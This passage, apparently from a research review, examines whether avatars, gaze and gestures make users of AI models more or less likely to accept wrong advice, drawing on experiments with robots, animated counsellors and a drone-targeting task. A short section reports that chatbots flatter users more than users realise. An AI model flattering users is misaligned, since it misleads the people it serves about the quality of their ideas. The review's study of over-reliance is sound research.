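2. These are cues that the user is dealing with a social being.
3. The cues bring a heuristic to mind, for example that experts can be trusted if the avatar looks like a doctor.
4. The user judges the answer to be good, and therefore credible, with little attention to its content.

The cue can affect the user's judgment only if the user notices it, the heuristic comes to mind easily, and the heuristic seems relevant to the question.

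One of these shortcuts, the machine heuristic, favours assistants without faces. It is the assumption that a machine is objective and free from ideological bias. In an experiment by Sundar and Nass, people rated identical news stories as better when they thought a computer, rather than editors, had selected them. Sundar predicted that a humanlike appearance would weaken this effect. A social presence heuristic could take its place, but Sundar expected it to help mainly with social and emotional content. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect that a face will make people less likely to accept answers to factual questions.

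Some evidence suggests that people follow AI agents less when the agents seem more humanlike. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and decided whether to change their own. The more humanlike they thought the agent was, the less often they changed their answers. In a second experiment, on moral judgments, people liked a humanlike voice agent more but followed a robotic one more. Scott-Sharoni attributes this to people seeing machines as more objective. If so, giving an assistant a face would lead users to reject some wrong answers, but also some right ones.

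The machine heuristic may be fading, however, and if users no longer make that assumption, a face can't weaken it. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) had 233 people judge accurate and inaccurate claims labelled as coming from a human journalist or an AI news bot. The label made no overall difference. In an analysis added afterwards, it mattered only to people who strongly believed in the heuristic.

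There is also a negative version, which Molina and Sundar (2022) describe in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* as the belief that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgments. A face might weaken that belief and so make people more likely to accept advice about, say, a family quarrel. A chatty tone seems to weaken it even without a face, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

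The theory includes so many heuristics that it can explain almost any result after the fact. Researchers therefore need to say in advance which heuristic they expect people to use, and measure who holds it. *Machine heuristic* (2024) provides a seven-item questionnaire for measuring the machine heuristic. If people are relying on that heuristic, adding a face should reduce acceptance most among those who score high on it, and mainly on factual questions.

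Giving an assistant a face may also make it feel more like a person without making its answers seem any more likely to be right, if two findings about chatbots hold for avatars. In an experiment with about 2,400 people, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) found that a more humanlike design made a chatbot seem more like a person but no more intelligent or competent. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) cites a study of general knowledge in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious.

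### Attention can go to the face instead of the answer

A moving face draws a user's attention, so the user may take in less of the assistant's reasoning. They may then miss a flaw and accept a wrong answer, or miss good reasons to change their mind and stick with a wrong answer of their own.

Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock showed in 1976 that distraction made people more receptive to weak arguments, because they had less chance to think of objections, and less receptive to strong ones. An avatar that distracts users should therefore make them accept more poorly supported answers and fewer well supported ones. They should also remember less of what it said, which a memory test like the one Ehret proposes could detect. If they remember as much as text users but accept more wrong answers, distraction is probably not the reason.

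However, wrong answers don't always come with weak arguments. Language models can give fluent, plausible reasons for false claims, and a distracted user would find those less convincing too. People may also notice that a display is distracting and compensate. Sundar suggests they may then examine the content more carefully.

### Mistakes may be forgiven or resented

Most people expect a calculator to be right every time, so a single wrong sum suggests it is broken, but they expect other people to make occasional mistakes. If a face makes users judge an assistant by human standards, each mistake may reduce their trust less, and they may keep accepting its answers after they should have become wary. Experiments on trust resilience (slower loss of trust as an adviser's mistakes accumulate) test this idea.

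A face could also make users more likely to reject wrong answers. Someone who sees an attentive, expressive figure may expect it to understand them as a person would, and so find an obvious mistake more jarring. Communication researchers call this expectation violation. Sundar similarly argues that impressive technology can lead users to expect equally impressive content. A disappointed user may also reject the assistant's correct answers.

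The forgiveness and disappointment accounts differ mainly in how quickly acceptance should fall after the assistant's first visible mistake. If people are more forgiving of an assistant with a face, acceptance should fall more slowly than it would without one. If the face raised their expectations and the mistake disappointed them, it should fall faster. An experiment with only one wrong answer can't test this. Researchers could also ask people before they start how often they expect the assistant to be right. The forgiveness account implies that a face lowers this estimate or doesn't change it, while the disappointment account implies that a face raises it. If a face lowers the estimate, users should also be slightly warier of the assistant's advice from the start, which proponents of the forgiveness account tend to overlook.

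Scott-Sharoni's third experiment offers some evidence of resentment. According to Georgia Tech, people played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate with or betray the other. Over time they cooperated less with a humanlike agent, while their cooperation with a robotic one stayed steady. But betrayal in a game gives people a reason to retaliate that they don't have when an assistant gets a fact wrong, such as the capital of Australia.

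### A near-human face can be unsettling

The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people like robots more as the robots look more human, until they look almost human. Liking then drops sharply into unease, a dip Mori called the uncanny valley. One explanation is that small flaws in a realistic face are easy to see. Another, from the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, is that people are disturbed by signs that a machine can feel, because they think only living beings can.

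An uneasy user may distrust the assistant and reject its advice. If this happens, acceptance should be lower for a nearly human face than for either a cartoon or a convincing human face. If acceptance instead falls steadily as the face becomes more human, the machine heuristic is the better explanation.

In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) found an effect similar to the uncanny valley in what an agent says. In a scripted counselling session, 193 Korean students chatted with an AI counsellor shown as either a photograph of a woman or a picture of a faceless robotic device. The counsellor gave only facts, told a painful story it had heard from someone else, or told the story as its own experience. With the robotic picture, students rated intimacy and social presence highest for the second-hand story and lower when the counsellor claimed the experience as its own.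 With the photograph, ratings generally rose as the counsellor revealed more.

The problem may therefore be a mismatch between how an agent looks and how it talks, more than its human likeness. But the highest ratings came from a group from which the researchers had removed 21 unusual responses, so this result needs repeating. Participants also rated only the counsellor's competence and never had to accept or reject a wrong answer.

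### Flattery and hesitation may be easier to notice

Flattery in text can be easy to miss, and *Technological folie à deux* reports that users typically underestimate how much chatbots flatter them. If an embodied assistant smiled warmly and nodded eagerly at a poor idea, the flattery might become obvious, and the user might then discount the agreement. A pause and a sideways glance could look like doubt and prompt the user to check the answer.

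Whether an avatar's hesitation helps users depends on what causes it. If the avatar hesitates only when the model is unsure, users should reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. If the pause comes from a slow server, they will become suspicious of good and bad answers alike. An experimenter could test this by comparing pauses that match the model's uncertainty with the same number of random pauses. Flattery needs a similar test, because an assistant can praise a user who happens to be right.

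### An avatar also changes pace and effort

A text answer stays on the screen, where the user can skim it, reread a suspicious sentence or copy it into a search engine. A spoken answer goes by at the speaker's pace, so the user has to remember a claim to question it, and has to interrupt or wait before replying. This makes checking harder, and some users will accept a wrong answer just because they don't want to make the effort to go back to it.

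Each explanation for greater acceptance has a version that doesn't require a sense of presence. People may not object because the avatar has already moved on to the next point. They may find a talking figure credible because they trust what they can see and hear more than what they read. A bouncing logo can distract people from an answer as much as a face can. And a user who seems to forgive an assistant's mistakes may only have decided that looking elsewhere is too much work.

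Modality can also work against the avatar. Sundar cites several studies in which students preferred text, or text with pictures, to audio and video for news or educational material. Sundar suggests that they associated text with newspapers and their stricter editing.

A fair test of presence would keep the words, voice and timing the same and change only the face. Replacing the face with a moving abstract shape would show how much of the effect comes from movement alone. Giving everyone a transcript would test whether users over-rely on the assistant because its answers are hard to check. If the extra over-reliance disappears when users can reread the answer, that difficulty was probably the cause.

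### What a mediation analysis can show

Researchers often test whether presence is responsible with a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cue into a part that passes through presence and a part that doesn't. The part that passes through presence is the indirect effect:

indirect effect = (change in presence caused by the cue) × (difference in acceptance that goes with one extra point of presence, among people who saw the same version).

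The direct effect is whatever remains of the total. In this invented example, half the users are sceptical and half are easygoing:

| Invented example | Presence rating | Accept wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Text, sceptical users | 2 | 20% |
| Text, easygoing users | 4 | 40% |
| Avatar, sceptical users | 3 | 30% |
| Avatar, easygoing users | 5 | 50% |

Suppose presence does not affect acceptance. The avatar talks too fast for people to check what it says, and this alone raises acceptance by 10 percentage points. The avatar also raises presence ratings by one point. Easygoing people give higher presence ratings and accept more advice whichever version they use, so each extra point of presence goes with 10 percentage points more acceptance. The analysis multiplies the one-point rise in presence by 10 and wrongly attributes the whole increase in acceptance to presence.

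If the avatar then slows down and acceptance returns to 20% and 40%, it no longer changes anyone's answers. But the analysis still gives an indirect effect of 10 points, cancelled by a direct effect of −10 points.

The error arises because the experimenter randomly assigned people to text or avatar, but not to a level of presence. Random assignment can show that the avatar raised presence and changed acceptance, but not that the rise in presence caused the change in acceptance. Measuring how easygoing people are would help in this example, but other traits could cause the same problem. People also usually rate presence after receiving the advice, so agreeing with the assistant may have made it feel more present.

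Jang and colleagues found that a counsellor with a robotic picture got lower anthropomorphism ratings when it claimed the pain as its own than when it told a second-hand story. Their analysis attributed lower trust in the counsellor to these lower ratings. The researchers assigned the stories at random, but participants rated anthropomorphism and trust in the same questionnaire, so a general dislike of the counsellor could have lowered both.

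A model can fit trust ratings well without explaining why they differ between agents. In *Humans vs. Robots*, a study of pointing cues, the type of agent and four perceived traits together explained about 49% of the variation in trust ratings. But the type of agent significantly changed only one of those traits, anthropomorphism. So likeability and perceived intelligence could not have explained much of the difference in trust between agents, however strongly they correlated with trust overall.

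Mediation analysis is more useful for casting doubt on an explanation. If a cue raises presence but people who feel more presence accept no more wrong advice, presence is unlikely to explain much of the cue's effect on acceptance. Kyrlitsias, Michael-Grigoriou and colleagues (2020), in *Social Conformity in Immersive Virtual Environments*, found this pattern in virtual reality, although they did not run a formal mediation analysis. Their 38 participants compared the lengths of lines after hearing four virtual figures answer, sometimes wrongly. In one version the figures looked straight ahead, and in the other they turned to look at whoever was answering.

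Eye contact made the figures feel more present and made participants less confident in their own answers, but it did not detectably increase conformity to wrong answers (p = .823). The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Participants who felt more presence did not conform more in either version (correlations of −0.25 and −0.12). The figures did have influence, since about 63% of participants conformed to some extent. Kyrlitsias and colleagues suggest that people followed the figures because they seemed reliable, not because they seemed human. They expect presence to matter more for moral judgments, where people are likely to consider a human more reliable than a computer.

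## Do gaze and gesture make people more likely to follow advice?

Gaze and gesture sometimes make people more likely to follow advice, but there is little evidence, and some of it suggests the opposite effect. One gesturing robot was much more persuasive when it also looked at people. In a larger experiment, an animated health counsellor was most persuasive when it barely moved. How much people like or trust an adviser poorly predicts whether they will follow its advice.

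These experiments measured compliance (doing what someone suggests) or persuasion (a change in attitude or intention). None of them included deliberate errors in the advice.

### A gesturing robot should look at its listeners

Ham, Cuijpers and Cabibihan (2015), in *Combining Robotic Persuasive Strategies*, tested gaze and gesture separately and together. Nao, a small humanoid robot, told Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf to 64 people, two at a time. The researchers had filmed a professional actor telling the story to two listeners, then programmed the robot with 21 of the actor's gestures and eight kinds of gaze. Nao's eyes are fixed lights, so it looked at people by turning its head. In the versions with gaze, it looked equally at the two listeners, and in the versions without, it stared at a point midway between them.

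The listeners then rated the lying boy on nine scales, such as bad to good, running from −3 to +3. The moral of the story is that lying is wrong, so a lower rating meant more persuasion. These are the average ratings from the 48 people in the main analysis:

| Rating of the lying boy (lower means more persuaded) | Robot did not look at listeners | Robot looked at listeners |
|---|---|---|
| No gestures | 0.27 | 0.45 |
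| Gestures | 0.95 | 0.07 |

Averaged over both rows, gaze lowered the rating from 0.61 to 0.26, about 0.6 standard deviations (p = .03). Gestures made no difference on average, because they helped slightly when the robot looked at its listeners and clearly hurt when it did not.

Gaze made the robot more persuasive only when it also gestured (bottom row). When the robot kept its arms still, looking at people made it slightly less persuasive, if anything. The robot that used both cues scored highest, but it was not significantly more persuasive than the robot that used neither. The experiment's evidence that gestures without gaze reduce persuasion is therefore stronger than its evidence that gaze and gestures together increase it.

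Ham and colleagues suggest that listeners felt the robot was trying to persuade someone else. That is plausible, but the robot never turned towards the other listener. Listeners may instead have found it odd that its arms moved while its head stayed still.

These averages are imprecise because each version had about 12 people. The researchers left out 16 people whose answers about whether the robot looked at them didn't match the version they saw, but including them gave the same pattern. Each pair of listeners also shared a room and a performance, so their reactions may not have been independent.

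The robot's persuasiveness changed, but neither gaze nor gesture significantly affected how humanlike, lifelike, likeable, intelligent or safe people rated it. The experimenters would not have detected the effect from these ratings alone.

Judging a character in a fable is also different from taking advice. *Designing persuasive robots* (Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu, 2012) tested advice-taking more directly by measuring whether 32 people complied with a robot's suggestions. The robot used vocal cues, bodily cues (which included gestures), both or neither. People complied more when it used non-verbal cues, and bodily cues worked better than vocal ones. This is the most direct evidence that a robot's movements can increase compliance. But 32 people is a small sample to divide among four versions, and the study didn't test gestures separately from the other bodily cues, so it doesn't show how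 much gestures contributed.

Ham and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment on gaze alone by Shinozawa and colleagues, in which a robot influenced people's decisions more when it moved its eyes or head towards them. They also describe an earlier study in which giving an artificial adviser either a voice or a robot body made it more persuasive, but giving it both was no better than one. The effects of social cues evidently don't simply add up, so a designer can't assume that adding a face to an assistant with a persuasive voice will make it more persuasive.

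### The counsellor that barely moved persuaded people most

In *Navigating the Combinatorics of Virtual Agent Design Space to Maximize Persuasion*, Parmar, Ólafsson and colleagues (2020) tested an animated counsellor on a screen, which is closer to today's assistants than a robot is. In a conversation of about ten minutes, the counsellor encouraged people to appoint a health care proxy, someone who makes medical decisions for them if they become unable to. The 305 participants, recruited online in the United States, chose their replies from menus.

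The counsellor followed the same script in every version but moved in one of three ways. In some versions, it moved only its lips. In others, software matched stock gestures to the speech. In the rest, an animator copied the movements of a human counsellor from video. The researchers also varied the voice (recorded or synthetic) and the drawing style (realistic or cartoon), which made 12 versions in all.

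The counsellor asked people at the start and end of the conversation how committed they were to getting a proxy, on a ten-point scale. The study measured persuasion as the change between the two answers.

| Average result | Lips only | Stock gestures | Hand-animated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in commitment | +1.35 | −0.04 | +0.41 |
| Satisfaction with the counsellor (out of 7) | 4.44 | 4.96 | 5.08 |
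| How well the counsellor suited the job (out of 7) | 4.61 | 5.59 | 5.43 |

People preferred both gesturing counsellors to the one that moved only its lips, but the lips-only counsellor persuaded them most. It was about 0.7 standard deviations more persuasive than the counsellor with stock gestures and 0.45 more than the one with hand-animated gestures.

Parmar and colleagues suggest that the movement distracted people from information they needed for the decision. This fits with earlier work, since the argument for naming a proxy is strong and Petty, Wells and Brock found that distraction makes strong arguments less persuasive. Distraction would also explain why the hand-animated gestures did better than the stock ones, if natural movement is less distracting. But the experiment did not include weak arguments or test memory, so this explanation is still a guess.

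Trust didn't predict persuasion (the correlation was 0.007). A recorded human voice raised trust but didn't affect persuasion. Animation did affect persuasion, though its effect on trust wasn't significant.

This result has several limitations. Participants' commitment already averaged 7.35 out of 10 before the counselling, so those who started lower had more room to move. Judging by the reported statistics, the persuasion analysis included only about 230 of the 305 participants. The decision was hypothetical for most participants, and nobody checked whether they later appointed a proxy. The counsellor itself asked about their commitment, so some may have answered out of politeness, although politeness should have favoured the figures they liked more.

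The least persuasive counsellor used stock gestures, and the least persuasive robot gestured without looking at anyone. In both experiments, movement that didn't fit the situation was less persuasive than hardly any movement. Research on presence found something similar about badly timed gaze. Studies that use crude animation may therefore underestimate how persuasive a well-animated assistant could be.

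The most persuasive counsellor still had a face, a voice and moving lips. The experiment therefore shows that extra movement can make a counsellor less persuasive, but it doesn't show that text would have been more persuasive.

### People can like an adviser more without following it

Xu et al. (2023) combined the results of many studies in two meta-analyses and found that robots' social cues had small effects overall on social presence and trust, while facial cues and movement had medium to large effects. This gives us good reason to expect a moving face to raise trust, but given the experiment on health counselling, we shouldn't assume that people will then follow the advice they are given.

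A face doesn't always raise trust. In *Facial expressions in conversational AI* (Petr and De Sainte Maresville, 2025), 48 people at a French university used two chatbots. KukiAI had a simple animated face that smiled or looked concerned depending on the emotional tone of the user's messages, while ChatGPT used plain text. Participants brought each chatbot a personal question and a formal task, then rated it on five-point scales.

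The chatbot with a face scored higher than the text chatbot for emotional closeness (3.09 against 2.44) and empathy (3.23 against 2.45). Trust did not differ significantly. People found the text chatbot more transparent and rated its advice higher (3.44 against 2.90).

Petr and De Sainte Maresville conclude that emotional expressions can make advice seem less objective. But KukiAI and ChatGPT are different systems that give different answers, so people may have preferred ChatGPT's advice because it was better, or because they had already used ChatGPT in their coursework. Petr and De Sainte Maresville also report that facial expressions raised satisfaction, but the printed coefficients, read in the same way as those for empathy and advice quality, give 2.66 with the face and 3.96 without. The study shows that people can feel closer to one chatbot while thinking more highly of another's advice,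 but it can't show that facial expressions caused the difference.

The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions (NIM), a German consumer research institute, ran a much larger experiment and looked at decisions as well as ratings. About 4,500 people in the United States imagined that they had money to invest and met a financial adviser online. NIM's *Research Spotlight* describes the advisers:

- a professional actress
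- a filmed robot called Furhat
- a virtual robot with a humanlike face
- a virtual robot with a plastic face
- a text-based website.

Some participants had eye contact with their adviser and others did not. The adviser proposed an investment, and participants decided how much to put in and whether a person or a machine should manage it. The researchers then simulated the investment and paid participants according to how it performed.

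People who had eye contact with a robot adviser trusted it more, liked it more and thought it more competent. NIM describes these differences as significant but "not huge". Eye contact did not directly lead people to invest more.

This null result deserves more weight than most because it comes from so many participants. If the groups were equal in size, about 1,500 people had a robot adviser that made eye contact and another 1,500 had a robot adviser that didn't. A comparison of that size would probably detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation.

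NIM reports a weak indirect link, in which eye contact raised trust, and people with more trust took more risk and invested more. Indirect effects like this shrink at every step. For instance, if eye contact raised trust by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of trust went with 0.2 standard deviations more investment, the indirect effect would be only 0.04 standard deviations. Even that estimate may be too high, because people who trust strangers easily may also be bolder investors.

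Appearance seems to have mattered more than eye contact. People who met a robot adviser found the recommendation more relevant than those who used the website, and they were more likely to choose machine management. They may have become more confident in machines after meeting one that seemed capable. But the robots differed from the website in several ways, including having a voice, so the change in behaviour can't be attributed to gaze.

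### What the research on customer service adds

Most research on the consequences of social presence comes from marketing, where the artificial partner is usually a chatbot or robot serving customers. Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues (2026), in *Automated social presence in artificial agents*, combined 165 studies involving 54,917 participants. Automated social presence is an artificial agent's ability to make people feel they are interacting with someone who is socially present. *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, an earlier article on service robots, introduced the term.

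Juquelier and colleagues found that automated social presence correlated strongly and positively with customer satisfaction, engagement and loyalty, and more weakly with psychological well-being. These outcomes don't include following advice. Loyalty is perhaps the closest, but a loyal customer can still ignore an assistant's recommendations. The findings are also correlational, so they don't show how much a company would gain by adding a face to its assistant.

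Their mediation analysis found that presence affected these outcomes through social cognition and psychological ownership. Social cognition means people's impressions of the agent as a social partner, such as how warm and competent it seems, and psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine". The two routes lead to different outcomes, so an agent could do well on one measure and poorly on another. For advice, perceived competence probably matters most, since it bears on whether the answer is right. Ownership might keep someone using an assistant without making any particular answer more convincing.

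The meta-analysis also looked for combinations of features that are associated with social presence. It considered what the agent knows about, how it communicates, how flexibly it interacts, its appearance, its name and whether it is presented as female. It found several such combinations, so appearance is only part of the explanation. Gaze and gesture are finer details than any of these features, and a designer can't work out how much either one contributes from an average over 165 such studies.

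The effects of presence are weaker in emotionally charged encounters and in long-term ones. The long-term finding matters more for AI assistants, because people may use them every day for years. It also fits Heyselaar's suggestion that people treat machines socially only while the machines are new.

Some experiments have found conditions in which social cues do harm. *Empathic chatbots* (Juquelier, Poncin and Hazée, 2025) reports three experiments in which customers felt that chatbots expressing empathy were more socially present and gave better information, which raised satisfaction. But when customers felt short of time, empathy could make the experience worse. A talking avatar might have the same problem if its pleasantries delay the answer.

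Social cues can also backfire when the agent is selling something. *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* reports five experiments on persuasion knowledge, or what consumers know about how others try to influence them. In these sales settings, humanlike service robots came across as less sincere. The same avatar could therefore be more persuasive as a tutor than as a salesperson, since people have little reason to doubt the sincerity of an assistant that explains a tax form but might doubt one that recommends a purchase.

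### When does more compliance mean more over-reliance?

If an avatar makes people follow more advice, it may seem obvious that they will also follow more wrong advice. Whether they do depends on discernment, the rate of accepting right advice minus the rate of accepting wrong advice. If q is the share of advice that is right, the three quantities are related as follows:

over-reliance rate = overall acceptance rate − q × discernment.

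This follows from the definitions. Overall acceptance is a weighted average of the two acceptance rates, and the rate for right advice equals the rate for wrong advice plus discernment. When q stays the same, it gives

change in over-reliance = change in overall acceptance − q × change in discernment.

In this invented example, 80% of the advice is right, and both avatars raise overall acceptance from 60% to 70%:

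| Invented example | Accept any advice | Accept right advice | Accept wrong advice | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat | 60% | 66% | 36% | 30 points |
| Avatar that leaves discernment unchanged | 70% | 76% | 46% | 30 points |
| Avatar that improves discernment | 70% | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

The two avatars produce the same compliance, but one raises over-reliance by 10 percentage points and the other lowers it by six. An experimenter who measured only compliance would miss this difference. Here discernment has to rise by 12.5 points to keep over-reliance at the same level as with text, so a slight improvement isn't enough to prevent harm.

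An avatar could conceivably help people tell good advice from bad. Ham and colleagues cite a study in which people remembered a robot's story better when the robot looked at them more. If gaze also helps people take in an assistant's reasoning, they may be more convinced by good reasons and quicker to notice bad ones. But if a face only makes people more agreeable, their discernment stays the same and over-reliance rises as much as compliance does.

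The experiments on robots, health counselling and investment can't distinguish these possibilities, because none of them compared good advice with bad. An experimenter could find out by giving the health counsellor a second script with a poor recommendation and comparing how often people accept each recommendation.

Lower compliance isn't necessarily safer. Suppose a fidgety avatar distracts people, lowering their overall acceptance of advice by 5 percentage points and their discernment (acceptance of right advice minus acceptance of wrong advice) by 10. If 80% of the advice is right, their acceptance of wrong advice would rise by 3 points (−5 + 0.8 × 10). The counsellor with stock gestures persuaded almost nobody to follow sensible advice, but it might still have made bad advice harder to spot.

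## Do people follow wrong advice more often when a humanlike figure gives it?

People seem to follow wrong advice about as often from a plain machine as from a humanlike figure, at least when the adviser follows a script. In one experiment, 423 people worked with a machine that disagreed with them at random. They switched to its answer 68% of the time when it looked like a gesturing humanoid, and 65% of the time when it was a plain device that typed its verdicts. People often say they trust a humanlike adviser more, but in most experiments they don't take more of its advice. The main contrary evidence is a 2016 finding that people lost trust in humanlike advisers more slowly as the advice got worse. Researchers who tried to repeat that result in 2024 found little sign of it.

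The researchers wrote the advice themselves, so they could control how often it was wrong. But their advisers couldn't defend a wrong answer with plausible reasons, as a language model can.

### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments framed as drone warfare. Each participant played 12 rounds:

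1. Eight aerial images of buildings flashed up for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol over each one that marked its occupants as enemies or civilians.
2. One of the images came back without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence.
3. The robot gave its own verdict.
4. The participant answered again and rated their confidence again.
5. The participant either fired a missile or withdrew.

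The robot couldn't process the images. It disagreed with the participant in half the rounds, whether or not the participant was right. It told participants beforehand that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. Participants didn't learn during the task whether any answer was right, so they couldn't check how accurate the robot was.

The first experiment tested whether a physical body matters, because some earlier studies had found that people comply more with a robot in the room than with one on a screen. About half of the 135 students sat near RoboThespian, a life-sized humanoid robot. The others saw an animated version of it, projected at the same height. Both talked, gestured and changed their facial expressions in response to the student's choices.

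Students changed their answer 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed with them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. They rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent than the projected one (4.09 against 3.86 out of 5), but they were no more likely to follow it (p = .860). Showing the robot on a screen, where most embodied assistants appear, therefore did not detectably reduce its influence.

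The second experiment took place online and compared three versions of the robot:

| Version | Appearance | How it gave its verdicts | Changed answer after it disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gesturing humanoid | The animated robot from the first experiment | Speech, gestures and facial expressions | 67.9% |
| Talking machine | A device with cameras but no face or limbs | The same speech | 68.9% |
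| Text-box machine | The same device | A text box | 65.1% |

The humanoid and the talking machine had the same voice and the same lines, so comparing them isolates the effect of the face, body and movements. People followed the talking machine's wrong advice one percentage point more often, so adding a gesturing body to the voice gave the robot no extra influence. This comparison is the most useful one for a company thinking of giving its existing voice assistant an avatar.

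The talking machine and the text-box machine looked the same, so the 3.8-point gap between them must come from the way they communicated. But besides speaking, the talking machine reacted to what people did, for example by thanking them for changing their minds or insisting that it still disagreed, while the text-box machine only posted its verdicts. The experiment can't show whether people would have followed the text-box machine just as often if it had made the same remarks in writing.

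The humanoid and the text-box machine differed in all of these ways at once, and the gap between them was 2.8 points. This is the closest comparison between an avatar and text, although the text-box machine had also explained the task aloud at the start.

### Are the gaps between the versions real?

Holbrook and colleagues report that the humanoid and the talking machine both had significantly more influence than the text-box machine (p = .011 and p < .001). The percentages alone are weaker evidence of a difference. Each participant faced six disagreements, so each version produced between 828 and 876 decisions. Even if every decision were independent, the gaps of 2.8 and 3.8 points would each have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so either could be due to chance. The true uncertainty is larger because each participant made six of the decisions.

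The published test gives a stronger result because it compares people's answer changes after disagreement with those after agreement, using odds instead of percentages. People changed their answer in only 2.2% of cases after the robot agreed, so a tiny difference there can greatly affect the result. For instance, a rise from 1% to 3% after agreement would triple the odds, whereas the rise from 65.1% to 67.9% after disagreement increases them by only about 13%. The significant results may therefore reflect people's rare changes of mind after agreement more than how often they gave in to disagreement.

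Whichever test is better, the differences between the three versions are small compared with how much they all influenced participants. Participants abandoned about two-thirds of the answers the robot disputed, even though its verdicts were random and it had told them it could be wrong. This is a serious problem for designers of decision aids, and removing the robot's face would barely have reduced it.

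### Why the percentages are not over-reliance rates

Each round had only two possible answers, so the robot was right whenever it disagreed with a person's wrong answer. The 67.9% for the humanoid therefore includes both people who over-relied on the robot by giving up a right answer and people who followed it to correct a wrong one.

In the second experiment, 65.0% of first answers were right. Since the robot disagreed without regard to accuracy, about 65% of its disagreements should have been wrong advice and 35% right advice. This gives

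share of answers changed = 0.65 × (rate of accepting wrong advice) + 0.35 × (rate of accepting right advice).

The 2.8-point gap between the humanoid and the text-box machine could come entirely from a 4.3-point increase in over-reliance, which would mean the humanoid did harm. It could also come entirely from an 8-point increase in how often people accepted right advice, which would mean the humanoid helped. Larger changes in opposite directions could produce the same gap.

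The figures from the first experiment allow a rough estimate for the physical and projected robots together. Students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but only 53.8% of their final answers were right after the robot disagreed. If their first answers were as accurate in those rounds as in the others, they gave up about 53% of their right answers, which is their over-reliance rate, and corrected about 72% of their wrong ones. They changed their answers often, but more often when they were wrong, which gives a discernment of about 19 points.

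The same method does not work for the second experiment, where accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3% after the robot disagreed. Those averages imply that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues found the reverse. First answers may have been more accurate than usual in the rounds where the robot disagreed. Calculating a reliable over-reliance rate for each version would require separate counts of right and wrong disagreements.

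### People followed the robot because it seemed competent

In both experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to switch to its answer. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability to do the task at an average of 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. These results support the view that people follow machines because they think the machines are right, not because they are too polite to disagree.

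Perceived intelligence may also explain why the three versions had similar influence. Their average intelligence ratings were close, at 4.00 for the humanoid, 4.17 for the talking machine and 3.97 for the text-box machine. People might expect a device with cameras to be good at spotting a symbol in an image, so a face added little. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that a humanlike body could matter more for social judgments, such as working out what someone intends.

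The humanoid did leave people less sure of themselves than the text-box machine did, whether they kept their own answer or switched. Those who kept their answer lost 10.6 points of confidence on a 100-point scale when the humanoid disagreed, compared with 7.1 when the text-box machine did. Those who switched gained 2.6 points with the humanoid and 6.8 with the text-box machine. Kyrlitsias and colleagues similarly found that eye contact from virtual figures lowered people's confidence without detectably increasing conformity.

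High stakes seem to have made participants more careful about attacking. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike can cause. Participants were then less likely to change their answer if they had first identified the target as civilian than if they had identified it as an enemy, so it was harder to persuade them to attack than not to.

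The main weakness of the second experiment is that the humanoid didn't seem very humanlike. It scored 2.61 out of 5 for human likeness, barely more than the talking machine's 2.54, while the text-box machine scored 2.30. A body may add little once a machine can talk and react, or this robot may have been too crude to show the effect of a convincing face.

### Do people forgive a humanlike adviser's mistakes?

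Users discover some of the mistakes that real assistants make, and a face might affect how users respond. *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) tested this in three experiments where a computer, an avatar and a human adviser gave advice that gradually got worse.

In *Investigating Trust in Interaction with Inconsistent Embodied Virtual Agents* (Moradinezhad and Solovey, 2021), participants chose a number in a sequence, watched a video of the adviser and saw the number it recommended. They then made a final choice and learned the correct answer. The advice was right 100%, 75%, 50% or 0% of the time, depending on the stage.

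De Visser and colleagues found that people trusted a computer more at first than an avatar or a human, but lost trust in it faster. Trust in the avatar and the human was more resilient when people were more uncertain. These results fit the idea that people forgive humanlike advisers more readily because they expect less of them.

An invented example shows how trust resilience could increase over-reliance. Suppose there are 24 questions at each stage, and that within a stage people accept right and wrong advice equally often:

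| Invented example | Advice that is right | Accept the computer's advice | Accept the avatar's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 100% | 80% | 75% |
| Stage 2 | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| Stage 3 | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Stage 4 | 0% | 10% | 25% |

Over all 96 questions, people accepted about 35 of the 54 right answers from either adviser. But they accepted about 16 of the 42 wrong answers from the avatar and only 11 from the computer, so over-reliance was 37% with the avatar and 26% with the computer. People were warier of the avatar in the first stage, but it hadn't made any mistakes yet, so their caution didn't help them avoid wrong answers.

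The result depends on the advice getting steadily worse. If an assistant's advice gets worse for a while and then improves, people who keep trusting it will benefit, because they will still be following it when the advice is good again. Trust resilience is therefore a bigger problem when users ask an assistant about subjects on which it is less and less reliable than when it makes occasional mistakes.

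An adviser may not need a face to keep people's trust after a mistake. When the advisers used humanlike ways of repairing trust, the differences between them largely disappeared. Text chatbots already apologise for mistakes, which is a familiar way to repair trust, so adding an avatar might do little to make that trust more resilient.

### The attempt to repeat the result

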